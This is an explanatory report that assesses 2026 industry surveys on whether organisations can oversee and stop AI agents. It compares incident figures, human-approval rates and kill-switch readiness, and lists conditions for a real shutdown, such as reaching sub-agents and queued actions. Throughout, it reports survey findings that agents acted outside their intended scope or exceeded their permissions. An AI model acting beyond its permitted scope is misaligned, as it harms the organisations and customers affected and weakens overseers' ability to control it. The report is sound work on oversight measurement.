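# How reliable are industry surveys of AI agent oversight and control?

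## What are these surveys, and what would make one reliable?

Since 2025, security vendors, consultancies, professional bodies and trade publications have asked managers how they supervise AI agents at work and whether they can stop them. The widely repeated figure that 60% of organisations cannot terminate a misbehaving agent is a percentage of such answers, though people who quote it tend to treat it as a fact about organisations' systems. Its reliability depends on who answered, how they understood the question and how much they knew about the systems they were describing.

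### Agents, oversight and control

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over several steps, with limited human direction. For example, an online retailer might let an agent handle refunds. When a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, asks for a photograph and then instructs the payment system to return £40. An ordinary chatbot would explain the policy and leave the payment to staff.

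Oversight means people watching, approving or reviewing what an agent does. If a supervisor must approve every refund above £200 before the agent issues it, the retailer has a human in the loop for those refunds. A supervisor who reads a sample of refunds the next morning also oversees the agent, but too late to prevent the previous day's mistakes. Control means a technical or organisational measure that limits, records or stops what an agent does. At the retailer, this could be a daily cap in the payment system, a log of every refund, or a kill switch (a way to stop the running agent on demand).

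An organisation can have oversight of an agent without control, or the reverse. Staff may watch the agent on a dashboard all day but have no way to stop it, while a cap on its payments works even when nobody is watching. The companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents.

Even the word "agent" has no settled definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, call existing definitions "nebulous". For their catalogue of 30 products, they required autonomy, the ability to pursue complex goals, direct interaction with an environment, and generality. The refund agent would probably fail on generality, since it does one job. An article from the OECD's AI policy site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, reserves "agentic AI"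 for systems of several co-ordinated agents. Two managers with identical refund software could therefore disagree about whether their companies use agents, even before they reach a survey question about stopping one.

### Who runs the surveys

In a practitioner survey, people answer questions about the organisations they work for. Producers of such surveys on AI include security vendors, consultancies, professional bodies and the trade press. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is a typical survey from a vendor of defensive software. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), from a consultancy, reports the much-quoted result that 21% of companies say they have a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Professional bodies survey the occupations they represent. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security specialists, found that 56% of respondents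 did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. In the trade press, VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* (2026) draws on five parallel surveys from June 2026. VentureBeat describes the samples as self-selected, and it also runs a conference for the same industry.

Academics and statistical offices run the remaining surveys. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) questioned people who build agents. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers to a supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. The supplement has by far the largest sample of any survey here, but its published results cover where businesses use AI and what changes as a result,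 not whether anyone can stop an agent.

| Producer | Source | Respondents | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vendor | Darktrace | 1,540 | Security staff in 14 countries, at organisations with 500 or more employees |
| Consultancy | Deloitte | 3,235 | Directors and above in 24 countries, at organisations with AI in daily use |
| Professional body | ISACA | More than 3,400 | Professionals in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology |
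| Trade press | VentureBeat | 573 across five surveys | Self-selected respondents at organisations with 100 or more employees |
| Academics | Pan and colleagues | 306, including 86 with agents in production or pilot use | Builders of agents, reached through events, an online course and professional networks |
| Statistical office | Bonney and colleagues | About 117,000 | US employer businesses, sampled from an official register |

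These categories overlap in practice. The sponsor of a survey is the organisation that pays for it and usually publishes it, but a vendor can also pay for a survey that appears under a more neutral name. The security company Zenity commissioned the research behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), and the data-security company Rubrik supported Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026). (The first gives 47% of respondents as having had an agent-related incident, the second 98% of organisations.)

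### How a commissioned survey is made

When a company that sells monitoring software for refund agents commissions a survey, it usually wants publicity. Elmer (2026), an account director at the polling company Censuswide, advises clients in *Why great PR research starts long before the data comes in* to ask what would make someone click on the story. In *10 tips for PR pros and marketers*, Carufel (2023) reports that the research consultancy Researchscape tells clients to write a "dream headline" before they draft the questionnaire. Researchscape also wants a professional to check the questions for bias, and Elmer warns against forcing a predetermined conclusion. Still, the hoped-for story influences which questions the sponsor asks, and the sponsor may leave out questions that could only produce dull answers.

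The questionnaire sets the wording of the questions and the answer options. The research firm finds respondents, often through an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for payment, and were not drawn at random. Screening questions then remove people who do not fit, such as those whose employer is too small. Deloitte accepted only people involved in AI decisions or implementation at organisations that already had at least one AI system in daily use. It describes this population as being on "the leading edge of AI".

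Fieldwork, the period in which people answer, may take a few weeks. Researchscape put the median gap between the end of fieldwork and the press release at 62 days. Deloitte collected its answers in August and September 2025 and published them in January 2026. Anyone who quotes its figures at the end of 2026 is therefore quoting opinions more than a year old, about a technology that has changed a great deal since.

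During analysis, the research firm or the sponsor decides which answers to combine. Elmer points out that if 5% of respondents choose "never", a client can report that 95% do the thing at least to some extent. In the refund agent example, the sponsor could run a headline that 95% of retailers overrule their agents, even if a large group of those managers do so only "rarely". The headline would be accurate but would mislead most readers. Elmer also suggests looking at demographic groups when the main result disappoints. That is a reasonable way to find a story, but searching enough subgroups will turn up some differences by chance.

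Press releases and the articles that follow compress the result again, as happened with Deloitte's 21% figure for mature agent governance. Deloitte's report gives neither the survey question nor the base, which is the set of respondents used to calculate the percentage. Elsewhere in the report, 25% of respondents say their organisations do not use agentic AI, and another 52% report minimal use. If the base was the whole sample, nearly a third of the companies without mature agent governance could have no agents to govern. A later Deloitte article reversed the figure, saying that approximately 80% of organisations lack mature governance capabilities "such as" clear boundaries for agents, real-time monitoring and audit trails. This does not show that four in five companies keep no audit trail, although a reader could easily conclude that it does. A retailer might log every refund and still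 not call its governance mature.

### Reliability and validity

In everyday speech, a reliable survey is one that people can trust. Measurement specialists use the word more narrowly, to mean how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a measurement captures its construct, the thing it is meant to measure, such as the ability to stop an agent.

A survey answer can be reliable, in the sense of consistent, and still be wrong. Suppose the retailer's operations manager answers "yes" to "Can you stop your refund agent?" in both March and April, but the stop button closes the chat window while refunds already in the queue continue to go out. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) makes the same distinction in a trial of a method for scoring medical treatment plans. Two scores agreed well across repeated runs, with coefficients of 0.83 and 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement),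 but the paper treats the link between those scores and actual quality of care as a separate question, still to be tested.

A survey question can mismeasure its construct, the thing it is meant to measure, by covering too little of it or by also measuring something else. The chapter *Validity* in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a reference work for test designers, calls these faults construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. A question about whether a stop button exists covers too little if it leaves out the queued refunds. A question about "mature" governance may measure a manager's confidence, or loyalty to the employer, along with the state of the controls.

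One remedy is to state each step between the idea being measured and the final number. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on security tests of AI systems, describes four levels that social scientists use. For the refund agent, the first level, the background concept, might be the vague idea of "control". The second, the systematised concept, is an explicit version of that idea, such as "any member of the duty team can halt all refunds within five minutes". The third, the measurement instrument, is the survey question or a timed test of the button. The fourth is the result for one retailer. Many published surveys give the final percentage but leave readers to guess the explicit definition. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) notes that validity needs to be examined again in each new context, since a question that suits a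 retailer with one agent may mean little at a bank with hundreds.

### Where error enters

Survey researchers have a general framework for these problems called total survey error. In his section on it in *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik divides errors into those that concern whom researchers talk to and those that concern what they learn from the conversation. He also separates bias, which shifts the results of every repetition of a survey in the same direction, from variance, the random scatter between repetitions. A larger sample reduces variance but doesn't change the bias.

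Coverage error arises when part of the population a survey is meant to describe has no chance of taking part. Suppose, in an invented population of 10,000 retailers with refund agents, that 40% can halt refunds within five minutes. If the panel reaches only the 3,000 retailers with a security department, and 60% of those can halt refunds in that time, the survey will overstate the true figure by 20 points even if everyone answers perfectly. Real gaps in coverage can be wider. Every organisation in Deloitte's sample used AI daily, whereas the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use among American businesses at between 17% and 20%. Pan and colleagues, who recruited partly through their own networks, caution against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

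Sampling error is the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* organisations in which a share *p* says yes, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* (2026) reports a survey with a sample of 107. If 60% of respondents in a sample that size give a particular answer, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. For a sample of 3,235, it is less than 2. These margins assume a random sample, which an opt-in panel does not provide. The Census Bureau uses a random sample, but still warns in the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) that standard errors do not measure systematic bias.

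Non-response error occurs when those who decline a survey differ from those who answer. For example, a retailer whose AI agent paid out thousands of pounds in error may well ignore the invitation. Official surveys have this problem too. The Census Bureau's AI supplement had a response rate of about 10%. But the bureau starts from a business register, so it knows the state, sector and size of the firms that did not respond and can adjust the weights for those differences. It cannot adjust for enthusiasm about AI, because no register records it. Neither Deloitte's methodology page nor Darktrace's gives a response rate, so readers cannot judge how serious the problem is in their surveys.

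Measurement error is the difference between a respondent's answer and the truth. The operations manager may be thinking of the chat window, while the survey's designers had payments in mind. Small changes in wording can also affect answers. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any business function", which would include a shop that uses AI only to draft emails. Reported AI use could therefore rise after that date even if no business changed what it does.

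The last type, processing error, occurs when the data are handled. An analyst might merge "don't know" with "no", so that a manager who is unsure whether the refund agent has a kill switch is counted as saying it has none. Deloitte's report has smaller slips. One chart gives the sample as 3,325 instead of 3,235, and another assigns all 3,235 respondents to the Americas, although the country counts there add up to 1,590. The percentages for job roles in Darktrace's methodology add up to 112%, with no note that people could choose more than one. These discrepancies don't prove that the main findings are wrong, but they suggest that nobody checked the published numbers against one another very carefully.

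### Who relies on the figures

Boards and software buyers see these numbers in advice from consultancies. KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026) tells clients that 63% of organisations now require human validation of agent outputs, and uses this to argue for building such checks into daily work. The figure comes from KPMG's own quarterly survey, but the page credits it to *Fortune* magazine, so a hurried reader may think an outside source has confirmed it.

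Policymakers and researchers also use industry surveys. The OECD article on agentic AI cites a poll by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, as evidence that developers are taking up agents. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

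Of the 681 Europeans who answered ISACA's survey, 59% could not say how long their employer would need to shut down an AI system in a security emergency. SecurityBrief UK (2026) reported this under the headline *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds*. But a privacy officer who does not know the answer may work at the same firm as an engineer who does and has a written plan. The survey is decent evidence that many professionals in the respondents' roles lack this information, which is also a governance problem, but much weaker evidence that their firms lack plans.

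The same percentage can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. The *Validity* chapter states the general principle that a score's interpretation must be evaluated for each particular use, and that anyone who uses a score in a new way is responsible for finding evidence to support that use. Managers' survey answers are suitable evidence of whether they feel unprepared, provided the sample is sound. But if someone cites those answers to claim that companies cannot stop a refund agent, the survey may show only what managers believe about their systems. To find out what the systems do, somebody would have to press the stop button and count the refunds that still go out.

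## Do surveys that ask about the same thing agree?

Across surveys published in 2026, estimates of the share of organisations that have had trouble with an AI agent range from 31% to 98%. The surveys asked about different events, which explains part of the spread. But surveys about similar events also differ widely, and sampling error explains only some of those gaps.

### What counts as an incident

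Suppose the refund agent tries to pay a customer £400, above its £200 limit, and the payment system blocks the transfer. Whether the operations manager should report this depends on the survey. It would count in Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), which covers any action in the past year that "your organization did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize". It would also count in a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), which asked about agents that acted outside their intended scope, as Mascellino reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026). VentureBeat would class it as a near-miss. It would not count in a Harris Poll survey for the AI software company Dataiku, because the customer never received the money. That survey concerned agents that broke company policy in ways that affected the business or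 its customers, according to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026).

Other surveys use the word "incident", or a similar term, and leave the manager to decide what counts. The Cloud Security Alliance did this in its survey for Zenity and in another that Token Security paid for, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The software company AvePoint reported "breaches", according to Enterprise DNA. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, counted suspected incidents in one survey but apparently not in a later one, which DIGIT covered in *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

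The table groups the results by event. All rows except Salt's, which quotes the survey question, take their wording from press releases, research reports or news coverage, and that wording may differ from what respondents saw.

| Event | Sponsor and source | Sample and timing | Who answered | Published wording | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security incident | Gravitee | 750, published earlier in 2026 | Chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents | "experienced or suspected an AI agent-related security or data privacy incident" | 88% |
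| Security incident | Gravitee, via DIGIT | 900, published November 2026 | Senior technology leaders in the UK and US | "experienced an AI agent-related security or privacy incident" | 52% |
| Security incident | AvePoint, via Enterprise DNA | 750, published June 2026 | IT leaders worldwide | "at least one AI agent-related security breach" | 88.4% |
| Security incident | Token Security, via Cloud Security Alliance | 418, January 2026 | IT and security professionals | "experienced AI agent-related incidents" | 65% |
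| Security incident | Zenity, via Cloud Security Alliance | 445, September and November 2025 | IT and security professionals | "a security incident involving an AI agent" | 47% |
| Incident or near-miss | VentureBeat | 107, June 2026 | Self-selected, at firms with more than 100 employees | "a confirmed breach, or a near-miss caught before harm" | 54% |
| Action outside limits | Cequence Security, via Mascellino | 202, published August 2026 | IT and security leaders at firms with 1,000 or more employees | "acted outside their intended scope" | 65% |
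| Action outside limits | Zenity, via Cloud Security Alliance | 445, September and November 2025 | IT and security professionals | "exceed their intended permissions" | 53% |
| Action outside limits | Salt Security | Size not in the public summary, second half of 2026 | Not in the public summary | "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize" | 49.8%, confirmed or suspected |
| Policy breach with consequences | Dataiku, via The News International | 685, reported September 2026 | Chief information officers in eight countries | "break company policy in ways that hit their business or their customers" | 31% (UK 53%) |

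### Security incidents

Gravitee's two results are the hardest to reconcile, since one sponsor produced both. The incident rate fell from 88% to 52% within a year. DIGIT reports that the share of organisations running more than 150 agents rose from 7% in April to 16% in November, while the share of agents under monitoring and protection barely changed, from 56% to 57%. With more agents and almost the same share protected, incidents should have become more common. More likely, suspected incidents made up a good part of the 88%, or the two samples differed. The size of the earlier sample is also unclear. Gravitee's release describes 750 senior technologists, but OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* attributes the same 88% to a survey of 919 executives and practitioners, and leaves out the words "or suspected".

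In the November results, 58% of respondents said they had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident, but only 52% said they had experienced an agent-related incident at all. Some may have cut off an agent during an attack that didn't involve agents, or more than a year earlier. DIGIT may also have calculated the two percentages on different bases. If none of these explanations applies, some respondents contradicted themselves.

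The Cloud Security Alliance published its two surveys five days apart in April 2026. Both times it questioned IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes, and only a few months separated the fieldwork. The incident rates were 47% and 65%. For two random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂)

which comes to 6.5 points here. An 18-point gap is far too large to put down to chance. The wording may explain part of it, because the Zenity release specifies a *security* incident and the Token release does not. A refund agent that stopped working for a whole Saturday might count in one survey and not in the other.

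Rubrik's 98%, from the Economist Enterprise study, is even further from the other figures. According to the study's method note, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, fieldwork ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and every respondent's organisation already had agents in operation. That condition raises the rate, but not enough to explain the gap. In the Token survey, also from January, 82% of organisations had discovered agents they did not know about, so at least 82% had agents. Even if no others did, the 65% incident rate across all organisations would rise to at most 79% (65 ÷ 82) among those with agents. Rubrik's respondents worked at companies with revenues of at least $500 million, and company size may account for some of the remaining 19 points.

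### Actions outside an agent's limits

VentureBeat's figure of 54% comes from 107 organisations. Even if that sample were random, its margin of error would be about 9 points, so the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 45% to 63%. EMA's figure of 65% comes from a sample of 202, which gives a margin of just under 7 points. Chance could therefore explain the 11-point difference between the two figures, though only just.

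The two surveys' results are closer when the organisations are of similar size. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes a sample made up only of organisations with 1,000 or more employees. VentureBeat's rate was 49% at firms with up to 1,000 employees and 63% at larger ones, and the latter is close to EMA's 65%. Both totals also include near-misses, which about 36% of respondents reported in each survey. This is the closest agreement among the incident surveys, but VentureBeat's figure for larger firms is based on about three dozen firms and has a margin of error of about 16 points.

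(VentureBeat's headline may also be a point too high. Its percentages for organisations that had been "hit" fit a group of 57, and 57 out of 107 is 53%. The published 54% looks like the sum of two rounded figures, 18% and 36%.)

Salt's result is harder to explain by differences in wording. Its question is the broadest, since an agent that sent a harmless but unexpected email would qualify, and its total includes suspected incidents. It should therefore produce the highest rate, but Salt's 49.8% is the lowest. Presumably Salt reached a different kind of organisation, or people who knew less about what their agents did. Without the sample size and population, nobody can tell which.

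### Incidents that did damage

The figures are lower when surveys count only events that involved harm. They are 18% for VentureBeat's confirmed incidents, 29% for EMA's cases with measurable impact, and 31% for Dataiku's policy breaches that affected the business or customers. These rates are closer together than most of the headline rates, although VentureBeat's and EMA's still differ by slightly more than chance would explain.

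The Token survey does not fit this pattern. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, no respondent reported "zero material business impact". If that covers everyone who had an incident, 65% of organisations suffered material harm, more than twice EMA's rate, and no incident in the sample was minor. Perhaps the list of impacts made it awkward to answer "none", or respondents counted small disruptions, such as an afternoon of extra work, as "material".

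Dataiku's UK result, 53% against 31% worldwide, may come from a small sample. An earlier Dataiku survey had only 75 British respondents among 600, according to MSP Channel's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*. If the later survey had about as many, the UK figure's margin of error would be around 11 points. The gap is still too wide for sampling error alone to explain, but it could exist even if British agents behave no worse than others, because British firms may run more of them or their chief information officers may be more willing to admit a problem.

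### One survey, two headlines

In the Zenity survey, 53% of respondents said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and only 8% said that agents never did. The first result supports the headline "more than half of organisations". Zenity's chief executive used the second, which leaves 92% who didn't say "never", when he described scope violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations" in the Cloud Security Alliance's press release.

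The release does not account for the 39% of respondents between the two figures. They may have chosen "rarely", or they may not have known. A manager who has never checked whether the refund agent exceeded its limit cannot truthfully answer "never", but that is not evidence that the agent routinely exceeds it.

Changing the group that a percentage describes can alter a result just as much. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* applies EMA's 29% for measurable impact only to the 65% of companies whose agents had acted outside their intended scope, which would mean that 19% of all companies had a measurable impact. But TechInformed reports that 29% had an impact, 36% had a near-miss, just over a third had no known case and 1% were unsure. Those shares add up to the whole sample, so the correct figure is 29% of all companies.

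### Human approval

Survey results on human approval differ even more. In the Token survey, 53% of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but had people review riskier actions, and another 24% kept a human in the loop for most tasks, so 77% involved people in at least the riskier actions. In *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who’s Governing Them?*, a July 2026 report from JumpCloud, which sells identity-management software, only 25% of organisations required human review before high-risk actions.

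Most other results are closer to the Token survey's. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) cites a Stack Overflow poll in which 60% of developers and other professionals blocked agents from making unapproved changes. It also cites the 2026 AI Engineering Survey, in which 65% of teams using agents let them write data only with a human in the loop. Darktrace reports that 70% of security professionals require human approval for AI actions, but it asked only about AI used inside the security team.

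The answer options probably explain much of JumpCloud's low figure. In its survey, 44% relied on automated review after the fact, a choice that does not appear among the Token results. If a retailer has a supervisor approve large refunds and a program check all refunds overnight, its manager would fit the Token survey's mixed category but might choose either human or automated review in JumpCloud's. The surveys agree better on full autonomy, which is less open to interpretation. The figures are 13% in the Token survey, 14% in Darktrace's, 25% in the AI Engineering Survey and 26% in JumpCloud's.

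Some figures that sound contradictory are compatible. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), Zorz reports that 70% of 1,100 surveyed decision-makers said they now let AI take actions that would have required approval a year ago. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), Pogorelec reports that more than half of 3,600 surveyed decision-makers said they had AI that could act independently. A retailer that raised the limit on refunds its AI can issue without approval from £50 to £200 could say yes to both and still require a supervisor to approve larger refunds.

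### Did required human review fall from 40% to 25%?

JumpCloud reports that the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while full autonomy rose from 11% to 26%. With about 800 respondents in each survey, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 5 points, so it is unlikely to explain the 15-point fall in human review. Even so, organisations may not have changed what they do.

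JumpCloud's surveys differed in question wording, response options, sample composition and screening, so JumpCloud describes the trends between them as "directional" in its method note. The second survey included only organisations that used Google Workspace as their main office software. This could affect the results, because platform and attitudes to AI were related in JumpCloud's data. Of the organisations using only Google Workspace, 37% planned a significant expansion of AI, compared with 27% of those that also used Microsoft 365.

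The "six months" interval is also doubtful. JumpCloud's baseline for AI maturity matches its report *The Dual Disconnect* (2026), which drew on a September 2025 survey of 825 IT leaders. The second report came out in July 2026, nearly ten months after that survey. If the figures for human review come from the same baseline survey, "six months" is right only if the second survey was done in the spring.

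Another trend in JumpCloud's report raises a similar problem. JumpCloud says the share of IT leaders who call their organisations mature in AI fell from 40% to 23%. Elsewhere, it gives 23% as the share whose organisations combine AI maturity with business-critical agents and unified IT systems, which is a stricter test. The two figures may match by coincidence, but if they come from the same measurement, JumpCloud has compared a self-description with a composite score and reported the difference as a decline.

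The press release, JumpCloud's *New Study* (2026), mentions none of this. Its headline says that most organisations have abandoned human oversight of AI, but by JumpCloud's own baseline only 40% had required human review before high-risk actions, so most cannot have abandoned it. A week later, Krishna's post on the company's blog, *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (2026), repeated the fall as fact.

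Approval rules have plausibly loosened somewhat, and the 70% in Zorz's article supports this. But JumpCloud's data cannot show how much they loosened, or separate that loosening from the effects of changes to the survey.

### What agreement can show

Gravitee and AvePoint each surveyed 750 technology leaders, and both reported a figure of 88% for AI agent incidents. But Gravitee included suspected incidents and privacy incidents, while AvePoint reported security breaches, so two accurate surveys of similar organisations should have produced different numbers. AvePoint's figure for generative AI in general was almost the same, at 89.5%, which suggests that some respondents may not have distinguished between the two questions.

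Misattribution can also make surveys appear to agree. No-Code IRL's *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident* credits VentureBeat's figure to Gravitee. Anyone who collects statistics from secondary articles could conclude that VentureBeat and Gravitee had independently found the same rate.

Surveys that share a flaw can agree closely and still be wrong. If 600 of 1,000 retailers had a refund agent exceed its limit but only 300 noticed, two large random surveys with identical questions would both report about 30%, half the true rate. The real surveys are open to the same error. In EMA's sample, only 1% were unsure whether an agent had acted outside its scope, yet 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents and 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done over the previous 30 days, so many of the "no" answers must mean only that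 the respondent did not know of a case.

Better monitoring can make an organisation look worse because it detects more incidents. In Gravitee's November survey, financial firms had comparatively strong controls and the highest incident rate of any sector, at 66%. They may attract more attacks or notice more of what their agents do.

Disagreement between surveys is somewhat easier to interpret than agreement. The Cloud Security Alliance's 47% and 65% cannot both be accurate estimates of the same event in the same population at about the same time. But readers cannot tell from the gap which figure is wrong, and averaging the two figures would not help, because respondents may have been answering different questions.

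## What does "can intervene" mean to the person answering?

A manager who says her company can stop its AI agents could mean different things. At a retailer, for example, she could press the stop button on a refund agent's dashboard or ask the IT department to cancel the agent's login to the payment system. Either would count as stopping the agent, but each may leave something running that the other would have ended. Surveys seldom define "stopping", so respondents use their own definitions.

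### Seven conditions for stopping an agent

To stop a misbehaving agent in practice, an organisation has to meet seven conditions:

1. Someone on duty has the authority to stop it. A night supervisor who must first wake the operations manager does not.
2. A mechanism exists, such as a stop button or a way to cancel the agent's login.
3. A person or a monitoring program notices the problem.
4. The stop comes before the harm, or at least before most of it.
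5. The stop reaches every agent involved, including agents that the first one started and agents that another department set up.
6. The stop also ends queued actions and access rights. Otherwise refunds already in the queue still go out, and anyone who has obtained the agent's login can go on using it.
7. Staff have tested the stop on the system they actually run.

How quickly someone needs to be able to intervene depends on the system. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, the consultant Sultan Meghji recalls the trading firm Knight Capital, which accidentally reactivated a dormant program in August 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Stopping the program after an hour would have been too late. A retailer whose agent issues a dozen small refunds a day could probably wait until the next morning to stop it.

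Stopping one part of an agent often leaves another part running. Wondrasek (2026), in *The 35% Problem*, an article for a software company, explains that cancelling an agent's credentials (its keys and logins) blocks new connections but does not end work in progress. Ending the agent's session halts that work but may not stop sub-agents it has started, which keep their original credentials. Only a full shutdown that passes the stop signal to every sub-agent deals with both problems.

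People also can't stop an agent they don't know exists. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that, in the survey Token Security paid for, 68% of respondents had high confidence in their view of their agents, although 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully.

A survey that covers one condition can give a far more cheerful result than a survey that covers all seven. Suppose each condition holds at 80% of firms, independently of the others. The share of firms that meet all seven is then

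0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

or about one firm in five. Real firms that test their controls are probably better at the other things too, which would raise the share above 21%, but it could never exceed 80%.

### A retailer that meets three conditions

Suppose the retailer has given its operations manager written authority to stop the refund agent, the dashboard has a stop button, and an alert goes off when refunds exceed £5,000 in an hour. One Friday the agent starts refunding customers who never returned their goods. The alert goes off at 2:00 and the manager presses the button at 2:10.

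The agent takes no new cases, but 300 refunds already in the payment queue go out over the next hour, and the agent's key to the payment system still works. A second agent, which marketing set up to issue apology vouchers, keeps sending them to the same customers. Nobody had pressed the button before, so nobody knew this would happen. The retailer has authority, a mechanism and a way of noticing trouble, but fails the other four conditions.

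Suppose the manager had answered the 2026 surveys on the Thursday. ISACA, Salt Security and Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) asked about stopping or containing agents, and so did several other vendors. WRITER, which sells AI agents to businesses, surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 other employees. Okta and Saviynt, which sell identity software, surveyed security chiefs and other senior leaders. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covered 306 of them, and Saviynt's *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* (2026) covered 235. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that the backup company Keepit polled more than 300 IT decision-makers. The table follows the published descriptions of the questions, most of which are paraphrases.

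| Survey | What the manager has to judge | Her likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | How quickly she could halt an AI system after a security incident | Within 60 minutes | Pressing the button takes seconds, and she doesn't know about the queue |
| ISACA | Whether a documented shutdown process exists and staff test it regularly | It exists, but nobody tests it | She has the written rule and has never held a drill |
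| Salt Security | Whether the company can automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly | No | A person has to press the button |
| WRITER | Whether she could "pull the plug" on a rogue agent that was doing damage | Yes, very confident | She has a button and permission to use it |
| EMA, via Mascellino | Whether the company can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, using automation | Unclear | The alert is automatic and the stop is manual |
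| Okta | How fast the company could revoke an agent's access | Within hours | The IT department would have to replace the payment key |
| Saviynt | Whether she feels prepared to contain a compromised agent | Could go either way | "Prepared" has no fixed meaning |
| Keepit, via Campus Technology | Whether she is confident that recovery plans cover agents | Yes | The plan mentions the refund agent |

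The retailer would therefore count as well prepared in WRITER's and Keepit's results but poorly prepared in Salt's, even though the manager answered every question honestly. Kiteworks' 60% has the same problem. TechInformed's *A CISO's guide to the AI agents containment gap* describes it as the share who cannot terminate a misbehaving agent "quickly", so the manager's answer would depend on what counts as quick.

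### Not knowing and not being able

In ISACA's survey, the much-quoted 56% is the share of respondents who did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, so it measures what they knew. A further 32% said they could do so within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. About four in five of the 39% who gave a time therefore expected to need an hour or less. Applying that proportion to the respondents who gave no time would be as misleading as treating the 56% as unable to halt a system quickly.

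Respondents may also have had different systems in mind. ISACA asked about "an AI system", which could mean an agent with access to payments or a public chatbot that staff use to draft emails. An auditor can't halt a public chatbot, but might be able to get it blocked on the company network. Someone thinking of chatbots could reasonably answer "don't know" even if a colleague could stop the payments agent.

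Other answers from the same poll suggest that many of the stated times were guesses. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% of respondents report a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% of respondents (32 minus 12) expected to halt AI within an hour but had no such process, which is well over half of those who gave that answer. Some of them may have tested a shutdown informally, or once, but the rest were estimating the time for a shutdown that nobody had tried.

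ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found that a further 39% did not know whether a documented process existed. Since 56% did not know how long a halt would take, at least 17% of respondents knew whether there was a process but could not give a time. They would probably need a drill to give a better answer, since they had not learned the time from reading the document.

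In its release on the European results, ISACA drew a conclusion that its data do not support. It reported that 21% could halt an AI system within half an hour, and inferred that at the majority of organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for longer. But 59% of the European respondents said they did not know, so at most 20% gave a longer time, and the inference holds only if "don't know" is counted as more than half an hour.

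### Automatic, manual and fast

Salt Security reports that a "mere 17.5%" of organisations can automatically stop an agent that starts behaving unexpectedly in production. It also reports that most of the rest can intervene manually or by taking the whole application down, so the same survey could support the headline that most organisations can stop a rogue agent.

Automatic stopping does not depend on a person noticing the problem in time, but it can stop an agent by mistake. A rule that halts the refund agent above £5,000 an hour would shut it down in the week after Christmas, when thousands of customers return presents for good reasons. A retailer might sensibly choose an automatic alert and let a manager decide whether to stop the agent. Meghji, in American Banker, recommends controls that first slow an agent down, then restrict it, then require human approval, and only then stop it.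 A company that had automated every step except the final stop might still have to answer no to Salt's question.

EMA's result is higher than Salt's. Mascellino reports that 32.2% of EMA's respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means, while 54.5% needed hours and manual intervention. EMA's description is stricter because it includes detection and sets a time, which would normally lead to a lower figure. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of organisation. EMA's answers also combine speed with method. The retailer's manager stopped the agent by hand in ten minutes, which fits neither description. If EMA offered no better option, managers like her had to answer based on either speed or method, whichever seemed more important.

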